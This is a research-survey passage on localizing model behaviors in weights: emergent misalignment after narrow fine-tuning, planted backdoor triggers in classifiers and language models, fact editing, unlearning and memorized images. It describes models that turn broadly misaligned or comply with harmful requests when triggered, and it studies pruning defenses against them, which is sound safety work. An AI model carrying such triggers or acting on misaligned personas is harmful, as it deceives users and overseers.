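For a skill that comes from pretraining, such as writing malware, there is normally no earlier model that lacks only that skill. If researchers started from an earlier pretraining checkpoint, Δ would include everything the model learned after that checkpoint.

If a researcher instead trained the model to stop writing malware and studied that change, they would find one way of suppressing the behavior, possibly in different weights from the ones that produce it. The random-mask results suggest that many other sets of weights could also learn to suppress it.

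Pretrained weights are much less redundant than the changes fine-tuning makes to them. Yu and colleagues could discard 90% of the changes with little effect, but when they dropped just 10% of the fine-tuned model's weights, performance fell drastically, in some cases almost to zero. Sparse fine-tuning changes are therefore weak evidence that harmful compliance, or any other behavior that draws on pretraining, depends on few weights.

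Deleting weights from the finished model is more informative because it tests the weights the behavior currently depends on. When Orgad and colleagues pruned random weights as a control, harmful compliance hardly changed. Training a random set of weights may teach the model a new behavior even if deleting the same set barely affects its existing behaviors.

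## Emergent misalignment and planted triggers

Some unwanted behaviors appear only after someone trains a working model further. Two that researchers have tried to localize are emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broad misbehavior, and responses to hidden triggers.

### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers unrelated to code. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misbehavior largely disappeared.

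Studies usually measure the effect by having another model, the judge, score each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The share of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found 20% on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the share also changes when a different judge scores the same answers.

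*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misaligned models seemed to realign almost immediately after training on a few good examples, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were equalized, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A lower rate of misaligned responses is therefore weak evidence that an intervention has removed anything from the model.

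*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, citing 2025 papers by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that a single rank-one adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. On one MLP output matrix of the 8-billion-weight Llama, such an adapter would train only 18,432 numbers. As with the 13-number adapter for math, this figure doesn't measure how many weights the behavior relies on.

Different training runs also change a model in similar ways. Nadaf compared three versions of Qwen2.5-14B that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The three models' activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of the same kind.

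Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether such models also use the same attention heads. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on each of the same three subjects and estimated a direction for misalignment in its activations. They then copied each head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activations along that direction. Three heads were among the five that produced the largest shifts for all three subjects. Three random lists of five from the 368 candidate heads would almost never share even one head.

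Haseeb and Tahir tested whether these heads matter by replacing the outputs of the top five in each fine-tuned model with the outputs of the same heads in the original model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Training subject | Fine-tuned model | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
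| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The effect is large for the finance and sports models, but more than half of the misbehavior remains in the medical model. These rates come from only nine questions, with 16 answers to each. As with the safety neurons, the differences in output may also come from changes earlier in the network.

### Pruning before fine-tuning

Orgad and colleagues looked for individual weights, using the same three subjects and the three models from their work on harmful compliance. For each subject, they followed four steps:

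1. Fine-tune the original model on 5,000 examples.
2. Have the fine-tuned model answer 1,000 further prompts on the same subject.
3. Compute signed importance scores from those answers, set aside the weights that benign tasks need, and prune the rest of the top-scoring weights from the original model.
4. Fine-tune the pruned model on the subject and compare it with the model from step 1.

They counted a misaligned answer only if it was outside the training subject. Otherwise, a model trained on risky financial advice would seem broadly misaligned whenever it answered a question about making money with bad financial advice.

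Pruning at most 0.01% of the weights in Llama and at most 0.002% in the Qwen models reduced emergent misalignment in every combination of model and subject. Pruning a matched random set of weights had no such effect. Pruning the weights responsible for harmful compliance reduced misalignment only occasionally, and by much less, so the two behaviors seem to depend on largely different weights.

The pruned models still learned the narrow behavior. Orgad and colleagues had a judge rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly each answer showed it. The original models scored at most 0.54, and fine-tuning raised the score to about the same high level with or without pruning. This held even on the 1,000 prompts used to choose the weights, where pruning should have interfered most.

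In most cases, pruning weights chosen for one subject also reduced emergent misalignment after training on another. The lists of weights for different subjects overlapped more with each other than with a list for trivia questions. The transfer between subjects is stronger evidence than the same-subject results, because Orgad and colleagues picked the pruning settings that gave the lowest rate of emergent misalignment for the same subject.

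Pruning sometimes damaged other abilities. Removing the weights chosen for extreme sports from Qwen2.5-14B significantly lowered its scores on coding tests. Orgad and colleagues suggest that their choice of settings may have caused this.

The experiment shows how to prevent emergent misalignment, but it doesn't test whether deleting the same weights would repair an already misaligned model. It also shows that the behavior depends partly on weights that were in the model before the bad training.

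### What was already in the model

Nadaf reached a similar conclusion by studying directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models that Orgad and colleagues pruned. Before any harmful training, the model processed identical responses under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Since the text was the same, the difference in activations reflected the described speaker. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference in a space of 5,120 dimensions. The four sets had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance.

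Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without any harmful training, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. In a model that was already misaligned, however, removing the directions as it wrote its answers eliminated only about a third of the misbehavior.

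This intervention also eliminated the narrow behavior, unlike the pruning in Orgad and colleagues' experiment. But the two experiments' measures of narrow behavior aren't equivalent. Nadaf judged the narrow behavior by the same alignment ratings as the broad one, so anything that made answers safer overall would reduce both behaviors.

Acting on the weights was much less successful. When Nadaf blocked weight updates that would write into the shared directions, 26.6% of answers were still misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the block. Three attempts to edit the weights after training also failed. But all three used the same method to convert activation directions into weight changes, and Nadaf found that the resulting changes matched the actual weight changes behind misalignment only about as well as chance. The three failures are therefore stronger evidence against that method than against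 weight editing in general.

These results may be compatible with the pruning experiment. Suppose a weight of 2 multiplies a signal that is normally 0.1, contributing 0.2 to the reckless direction. If fine-tuning elsewhere raises the signal to 1.5, the contribution rises to 3 although the weight has not changed. Blocking updates to that weight would not prevent the increase, but deleting the weight before fine-tuning would. Neither paper tests this explanation.

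Other evidence also suggests that emergent misalignment depends on structure present before narrow fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations on questions before this training to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward. The prediction worked with activations from both the pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version, so some of the relevant structure probably dates from pretraining. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead emphasizes alignment training, proposing that it strengthens directions that support safe behavior on many subjects and that narrow fine-tuning suppresses or reverses them.

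### Pruning triggers in image classifiers

A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, an image classifier might label road signs correctly but mislabel any sign with a small sticker on it. The people repairing the model usually don't know the trigger, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

*Fine-Pruning*, a 2018 paper by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, proposes pruning neurons that are nearly idle on clean images, since these may respond mainly to the trigger. The method records each neuron's average activity on clean images, prunes the least active neurons first, and stops when accuracy begins to fall. It then fine-tunes the network on clean data to recover accuracy and weaken what remains of the backdoor. The method works best if the trigger has its own neurons, because neurons that also process ordinary images are not idle.

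Later defenses used other signs. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning* (2021), for example, disturbs neurons slightly and prunes those that most easily cause errors, since backdoored classifiers tend to predict the attacker's label when their neurons are disturbed.

These methods rely on a fixed set of labels. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that these methods transfer poorly to language models, where a trigger can change a whole passage of text instead of one label. Pruning methods designed to make language models faster don't solve the problem either, because they don't account for which neurons matter for safety.

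### Finding triggers in language models

An early study, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), worked with whole modules and found that the MLPs mattered most. More recent studies look for individual neurons, heads or directions.

Li and colleagues' method first searches for short strings that make the model answer harmful requests as it would harmless ones. It then compares each MLP neuron's average activity with and without such a string, and scales down the weights of the neurons that differ most. Across six models, altering only 0.1% of the neurons reduced the success rate of triggers by more than 95% while preserving an average of 97% of ordinary performance.

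*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains on/off switches for neurons in the attention and MLP parts of the model. One set of switches must stop the backdoor while preserving normal behavior, and another must reproduce the backdoor with as few neurons as possible. The method uses examples that contain the trigger, so it is better suited to studying a known backdoor than to finding an unknown one.

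They tested triggers that made a model refuse every request, comply with harmful ones, or mislabel news articles. The table shows how often the triggers worked on data from a different source than the data used to find the neurons.

| Model | Triggered behavior | Neurons switched off | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal | 0.42% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful compliance | 0.13% | 96.1% | 5.5% |
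| Llama-3.1-8B | Mislabeling | 0.14% | 100% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Refusal | 0.18% | 99.6% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful compliance | 0.13% | 89.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Mislabeling | 0.08% | 100% | 6.6% |

General abilities changed little. The weakest result was for mislabeling in Llama, where the trigger was a poetic style instead of a fixed phrase or string of characters. The same kind of trigger was easy to disable in Qwen, so the style alone doesn't explain the weak result in Llama.

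For the refusal trigger, Yu and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor neurons alone could produce the behavior. With only those neurons switched on, both models still refused whenever the trigger was present. But this took about 1.7% of the neurons in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen, roughly 4 and 38 times as many as the researchers had to switch off to stop the behavior. The behavior was also easy to produce, because the triggered response was a predetermined refusal.

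Results for attention heads are less consistent. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) disabled the selective attention of single heads in critical layers of Qwen2.5-7B, which reduced trigger success by 38% to 60%. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) found that several heads often focus on the same trigger words, so removing one may leave others with the same function. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), the best method for choosing which heads to remove depended on the trigger. A gradient-based method did best against triggers based on sentence structure, but two other methods did better against triggers based on writing style.

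Detecting a trigger and controlling its effect can involve different parts of a model. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gaperon, a family of English-French models. Gaperon's developers had included harmless triggers in the pretraining data, each of which makes the model continue an English text in French or German. Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a long list.

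In a middle layer of the 8-billion-weight model, some features detected the French trigger almost perfectly. They appeared in the attention output, the MLP output and the main activations, to which every layer adds. Switching off selected features in the main activations lowered the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. Switching off features in the attention output had no effect, even though one of them detected the trigger perfectly. A defender who pruned whatever responded most reliably to the trigger could therefore leave the backdoor intact.

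### Is late-added behavior easier to localize?

*SafeSeek* found small sets for triggers added by fine-tuning, which might suggest that such triggers are more localized than those learned in pretraining. Earlier work found that Gaperon's pretraining triggers reuse ordinary language components instead of forming an isolated circuit. But the two projects differ in their models, triggered behaviors and methods, and one counts neurons while the other counts features.

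Behavior added late in training can also reuse skills the model already has. Li and colleagues found that a trigger in Llama-2-7B made the later activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one. Such a trigger would need a way to switch behavior, but the model could produce the answer using existing skills. Nadaf's results suggest something similar for emergent misalignment. The switch might therefore be easy to localize even if the behavior it turns on is spread across many parameters.

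In each of Orgad and colleagues' three models, the candidate list for emergent misalignment was at least as long as the one for harmful compliance, which draws on skills from pretraining. These counts also don't support the idea that behavior added late in training is easier to localize. The evidence is weak, though, because they chose the length of each list by searching for settings that worked well.

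Access to the original model lets researchers see what changed and restore old outputs, as Haseeb and Tahir did, but it doesn't mean that the new behavior depends on fewer weights.

For a fair comparison, researchers would train two copies of a model on the same harmless trigger examples, such as Gaperon's language switch. One copy would see them throughout pretraining and the other only at the end, in amounts chosen so that the trigger worked equally well in both. Researchers would then run the same search on each copy, without using earlier checkpoints, and count how many weights they had to delete to cut the trigger's success by 90% with the same loss of other abilities. A third copy could learn the trigger late and then receive more ordinary training. If its trigger were as hard to isolate as the first copy's, that would suggest late-added behavior is easier to isolate because it is recent,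 and that further training removes this advantage.

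## Facts and memorized images: does finding the place help change it?

Developers may also want to remove a single item from a model, such as a private fact or a copyrighted picture. Orgad and colleagues could not isolate factual recall as a whole by pruning, but individual facts might still be stored in specific places. The best-known attempt to find those places, from 2022, also introduced a method for rewriting the facts.

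### Tracing a fact through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which follows a fact through a model's activations. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it runs the model three times:

1. The clean run uses the normal prompt. The model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
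2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. The restoration run repeats the corrupted run, but puts back one saved hidden state, meaning the activations at one token after one layer. The later layers then continue as usual.

If the answer returns in the third run, the restored state carried enough information to recover it. The size of this effect is

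indirect effect = *p*(Seattle | noise, one state restored) − *p*(Seattle | noise)

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the name, regained 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP contributions at that token regained up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name.

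### Rewriting a fact with a rank-one edit

Tracing concerns activations, so Meng and colleagues also wanted evidence about weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes W, the second matrix of one MLP. It treats W as a memory that turns a "key" k (the activity of the layer's neurons) into a "value" v = Wk (what the layer adds to the model's activations).

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first needs its key, k\*. This is the average activity of the neurons at the last token of "Space Needle" in texts with different openings. Next, it searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" while hardly changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". It then replaces W with

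Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how strongly the neurons are usually active, alone and together. Ŵ maps k\* exactly to v\*, and of all the matrices that do this, it disturbs the other stored pairs least.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, k\* is (1, 1), and C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first neuron is usually much more active. The edit then changes the output for any key (k₁, k₂) by 0.1k₁ + 0.9k₂ times the desired change. The Space Needle, whose key is k\*, gets the full change. A subject with the key (1, 0) gets a tenth of it, compared with half if the edit didn't use C.

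In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the edited model preferred the new answer to the true one almost every time, and it did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, it still preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that the MLPs in these layers store the facts.

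### Edits work where tracing finds little

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) instead asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether tracing predicts where each fact is easiest to edit. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, can recall. For many of these facts, tracing pointed to layers, such as 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that editors usually target.

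They edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers and calculated a rewrite score, the increase in the probability of the new answer as a share of the largest possible increase. They expressed the tracing effect as the share of the probability lost to noise that restoring activations recovered. For the Space Needle, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so bringing it back to 0.462 would be an effect of 0.5. Each restoration covered five neighboring layers.

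At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

Tracing had little variation to predict in these figures, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But the high scores are themselves evidence that a fact can be overwritten at almost any layer. Tracing also added little when Hase and colleagues fine-tuned one layer at a time, a method whose results varied more between layers. The choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variation, and adding tracing raised this to 75.8%.

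They also considered whether inserting a false fact was the wrong test, since knowing where a fact is might help more with erasing it. For each of five editing goals, the table shows the most additional variation that tracing explained beyond the choice of layer, across four editing methods.

| Editing goal | Most that tracing added (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Make a false answer probable | 0.2 |
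| Make the model give the answer from the corrupted run | 1.5 |
| Make the true answer improbable | 0.3 |
| Make the true answer more probable | 1.1 |
| Make the true answer probable despite noise on the subject | 3.2 |

Only the last goal uses the same noisy input as tracing, and it is the most closely related to the tracing results. Even for that goal, always editing an early or middle layer would work better than using tracing to choose the layer.

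Diffuse storage, with every layer holding part of each fact, doesn't seem to explain the main result. When Hase and colleagues tested 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing added only 0.2 points for ROME. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and a form of localization that sets activations to zero. All of these tests used short English prompts about simple facts.

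### Why the two questions differ

Causal tracing identifies where information about a fact passes through the network on its way to the answer. An edit can be made anywhere a change would alter that answer, and there may be many such places because every layer adds to the same running total. Suppose layers 16 to 20 raise the score of "Seattle" by 8. An edit at layer 6 that raises the score of "Paris" by 12 can change the answer without changing those layers.

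Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. If so, tracing would show which layers a model uses to store a fact, while ROME would show that other layers could store it instead.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) proposes a more specific mechanism, in which a rank-one edit activates a dormant pathway that has little influence in normal use but can affect later layers when active. This can happen whether or not the edited MLP stores the fact.

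So even an edit that generalizes to new wordings and doesn't change answers about similar subjects may leave the old fact in the network. This matters more when the aim is to remove information than to correct an answer.

### Forgetting facts stored in a known place

Unlearning means training a model to forget something. Many unlearning methods first locate the weights that seem to hold the target knowledge and then train only those weights, in the hope of protecting everything else.

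For example, in *SIMU*, Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025) restrict changes in the MLPs to neurons that seem to encode the target facts, though they still train the attention layers. They report that this preserves more of the model's other knowledge than the same training without the restriction. In Llama-2-7B, accuracy on questions about facts to be kept was 78.0% with the restriction and 72.3% without it. But the restricted model still answered 20% of the questions it was supposed to forget, compared with 10.3% for the unrestricted model. In the smaller OLMo-1B, the restriction improved forgetting and slightly worsened retention on the same two measures. Because the main comparison is with unrestricted training, any benefit could come from changing fewer neurons, regardless of which ones.

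Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, address both problems. They compare located neurons with an equal number of random ones and measure the whole trade-off between forgetting and retention. Their data are 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and the model should forget a tenth of them. They vary the strength of unlearning, plot retention against forgetting, and calculate the area under the curve. A larger area is better.

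They first tested three existing ways of choosing neurons. One uses the neurons' activity, and the other two, MemFlex and WAGLE, use gradients. In each case, they trained only the output vectors of the top 10% of MLP neurons.

| How the neurons were chosen | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activity | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

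Random selection did best in both models. It also did best on a second measure, which compares how much each model has forgotten when its general usefulness has fallen to 95% of the original level. Lee and colleagues had adapted MemFlex and WAGLE to work with whole neurons, which could have put them at a disadvantage. But the original WAGLE, which selects individual weights, also did no better than random selection.

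Perhaps these methods simply fail to find the right neurons. Comparing them with another localization method wouldn't settle this, since agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is correct, as *LACUNA* (2026) points out. Lee and colleagues therefore put the facts in a known place:

1. They trained all the weights of a model on the facts it should keep.
2. They chose 10% of the neurons at random and taught the model the remaining facts by training only those neurons' output vectors.
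3. They made the model forget these facts by training either the same output vectors or an equal number of randomly chosen others.

Knowing the right place made no clear difference. Lee and colleagues tried four unlearning methods on two models and used both measures, for 16 comparisons. Targeting the right neurons scored higher in nine and targeting the wrong ones scored higher in seven, and no difference was statistically significant (every *p*-value was above 0.3).

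Most unlearning methods optimize only the model's final output, so they might not benefit from being given the correct location. In a further test, Lee and colleagues trained each layer's MLP output to match that of the model from step 1, which had never seen the facts. Training the wrong neurons could match those outputs about as well as training the right ones.

The size of the regions may explain much of this. In Llama, the output vectors of 10% of the neurons contain about 188 million weights, or 2.3% of the model. Adewuyi and colleagues could teach a model a new task using a random 0.05% of its weights, so changes to a region this large can probably counteract a few hundred facts wherever the region is in the model. The result may not hold for much smaller regions. Lee and colleagues also note that ordinary training updates all the weights, so their artificially confined facts may not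 be typical.

If unlearning modifies the wrong neurons, the output vectors that learned the facts stay unchanged. Lee and colleagues' measures include a fairly demanding one, which records how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. But none of their measures shows whether a little more training would bring the facts back.

### Looking a fact up and reading it out

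Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that localization does help if researchers look for the components that retrieve a fact. When a model names an athlete's sport, early MLPs add the sport to the activations at the athlete's name (fact lookup). Later attention heads and MLPs turn that information into an answer (readout). Methods such as causal tracing choose components by their effect on the answer, so they can favor the readout stage. Blocking readout for one kind of question may leave the model able to use the fact to answer other kinds.

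Guo and colleagues used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. To find the lookup stage for 1,567 athletes in three sports, they trained simple classifiers to predict each athlete's sport from each layer's activations. The predictions improved sharply from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8, depending on the model, so the researchers selected the MLPs in those layers. For more varied facts, they identified the components that directly affect the answer, then looked for the MLPs that supply information to those components.

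In one task, they trained the selected components to make the model forget which athletes play basketball, while preserving other facts and its ability to predict general text. The table shows how often the model still gave the right sport, both in the format used for training and in a multiple-choice format. The last column shows the score on MMLU, the collection of exam questions. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing.

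| Components trained | Training format | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The problem is clearest with attribution patching, where the model seemed to have forgotten everything in the training format but still answered more than three quarters of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Training the lookup MLPs reduced that figure to 11%. Training the whole model also reduced it, to about 20%, so most of the improvement over the tracing methods didn't require localization.

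The failure of random components seems to conflict with the results of Lee and colleagues. But Guo and colleagues trained the random set with a learning rate chosen for causal tracing, which may not have suited it. The random set was also made up of whole matrices, not neurons scattered throughout the model.

In a second task, they edited models to assign 16 or 64 athletes to the wrong sport. In the multiple-choice format, models edited at the lookup stage gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. The researchers then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half these athletes and tested it on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. Here too, training the whole model, all the MLPs or random components was competitive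 with the lookup edit. The retraining test was uninformative for the more varied facts because no edited model regained more than 7%.

The models' activations are consistent with this explanation. After edits guided by causal tracing, a classifier could still identify the original sport from the early layers with nearly perfect accuracy. Its accuracy was lowest after edits to the lookup MLPs. But for a set of 16 of the varied facts, causal tracing did select 36% of the weights in the lookup MLPs, along with 30% of those in the readout MLPs. Attribution patching was much more biased toward the readout MLPs, selecting 60% of their weights and 9% of those in the lookup MLPs.

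These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who also found that the choice of layer matters a great deal. In their study, using tracing to choose a different layer for each fact failed. The lookup stage for the sports facts is instead one range of layers for all the athletes. Guo and colleagues judged the edits by whether the old fact stayed hidden in other formats.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) makes a stronger case that models store knowledge in particular places. It identifies hundreds of concepts in two language models that are each encoded in an individual parameter vector. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed the knowledge during inference. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts. But the test includes only concepts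 for which such a vector could be found, so it doesn't show how common these concepts are.

### Pictures tied to a few neurons

Image generators provide another test of whether deleting an item where it was located removes it from the model. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. Normally, different starting noise leads to different pictures. But for some captions in its training data, the model produces an almost exact copy of the caption's training picture every time.

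In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) used 500 captions of memorized pictures to look for the neurons responsible for memorization in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They searched the layers through which the text influences the picture. For each caption, their method, NeMo, switches off neurons with unusually high or low activity, adding more until the result of the first denoising step varies with the starting point. It then switches the neurons back on one at a time and selects only those that must stay off to prevent the copy.

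The median number of neurons was four for exact copies and 21 for pictures that the model copied only in part. In 28 cases, a single neuron was enough. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the similarity between the generated and training pictures from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. Even with 750 of the selected neurons off, the quality of other pictures hardly changed.

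By the usual tests, these neurons are necessary for the copies but not for most other pictures. It is less clear whether they contain the memorized pictures. Each neuron in these layers has only 768 weights, which seems too few for a detailed picture. Just two neurons, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, were involved in 17% of the exact copies. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out.

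### A route to the picture

In *Finding DoRI*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pictures were still in the model. They pruned it with NeMo and with Wanda, which removes individual weights from a different set of layers. Then they searched for other inputs that would make the pruned model produce a memorized picture, working with the numerical form in which the model receives a prompt. The table shows the share of memorized pictures that each model reproduced in at least one of ten attempts.

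| Model | Pruning method | Original caption | After searching for other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Wanda | 0% | 53% |

A long enough search could force a model to produce almost any picture, so the researchers ran the same search on pictures that the model had not memorized. The search reproduced almost none of them. The pruned models must therefore have retained information about the memorized pictures. Pruning ten times as many weights with Wanda did remove the memorized pictures, but it seriously damaged the model's ability to generate other pictures.

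The neurons that NeMo found were necessary for producing the picture from its caption, but other inputs could produce it without them. A component can therefore be necessary for one route to an output without storing the content. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found that blocking a fact in one format often left it available in another. Testing an ablation only with the original prompt can't show whether the neurons store the content or are just part of one route to it, even if the ablation involves few neurons and does little other damage.

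Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and conclude that memorization is not local. They generated 100 different inputs that all produced the same picture and found that the resulting activations differed about as much as those for captions of different memorized pictures. The weights that Wanda selected for pruning also varied. For two inputs that led to the same picture, the overlap between selections (the Jaccard index) was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's overlap was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others, but the higher values were mainly because NeMo selected few or no neurons in those layers, and the researchers counted two empty selections as perfect agreement.

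This is strong evidence that the two methods don't find a fixed store for each picture, but weaker evidence that no such store exists. Both methods choose weights by their activity, so they are likely to pick out whichever route an input takes through the network. The picture could still be stored in a small part of the network that all these routes reach and that neither method searched.

Kowalczuk and colleagues had more success fine-tuning the whole model. They repeatedly searched for inputs that produced a memorized picture and trained the model to respond with similar but different pictures. Afterward, a new search recovered only 2% of the memorized pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6% in version 2.0, with no loss of image quality in version 1.4. Low-rank adapters did not achieve this, which the researchers take as further evidence that removal requires changes throughout the model.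 But training all the weights doesn't show that all of them had to change, and the final test used the same kind of search the model had been trained to resist.

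## Models trained to store knowledge in known weights

Nobody knows where Stable Diffusion stores a memorized picture, so when a search finds no fixed location, researchers can't tell whether the search was poor or there was nothing to find. The same problem affects every attempt to check a localization method on an ordinarily trained model. Suppose researchers compare a method that ranks neurons by activity with one that ranks them by gradients, and the two lists overlap by 80%. Both methods could still be wrong, because both may favor neurons that take part in almost any answer. *LACUNA* calls this kind of check circular. It also cites earlier work in which attribution methods picked largely the same neurons for different memorized texts, which makes such lists a poor standard for judging other methods.

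To know where a model stores facts, researchers can choose the location before the model learns them. Lee and colleagues did this with facts about invented authors and found that knowing the right neurons made no clear difference to unlearning. However, their model learned the confined facts in a separate training stage. Gradient masking can confine some knowledge to a chosen location while the rest of the model keeps learning from ordinary text.

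### Choosing which weights learn from which text

In its simplest form, gradient masking adds one factor to the usual training step:

new *w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ − η · *m*ᵢ(*x*) · ∂L(*x*)/∂*w*ᵢ

Here *x* is a training text, η is the learning rate, and *m*ᵢ(*x*) is 1 if weight *i* may be updated on that text and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model has the four weights (0.5, −0.2, 0.3, 0), and its developers reserve the fourth for biology. For a text about biology, the slopes of the loss are (0.1, 0.3, −0.2, −0.6), and the learning rate η is 0.1. Ordinary training would change the weights to (0.49, −0.23, 0.32, 0.06). With the mask (0, 0, 0, 1), only the fourth weight changes, giving (0.5, −0.2, 0.3, 0.06), and setting it back to zero exactly reverses the update. The mask limits which weights change, but the model still uses all four to make its prediction. Over many steps, the other three may therefore settle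 on values that work well only in combination with the fourth, and deleting it could then harm the model's performance on other subjects too.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the general method. Training computes slopes backward through the network, from the loss to the earliest layers, and they multiply each link in this chain by an adjustable factor α:

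slope at *v* = Σ α(*v*, *u*) · (slope at *u*) · ∂*u*/∂*v*

The sum covers every value *u* that depends directly on the value *v*. Setting all the factors to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting any factor to 0 blocks the signal along that link for the chosen text.

In their experiments, Cloud and colleagues blocked signals at activations instead of individual weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with this. Blocking the signal at a neuron changes the slopes for weights in earlier layers, which disrupts their training. It also doesn't protect the neuron's outgoing weights, because the signal reaches them before it reaches the neuron. Masking the weights' own slopes, as in the four-weight example, avoids both problems.

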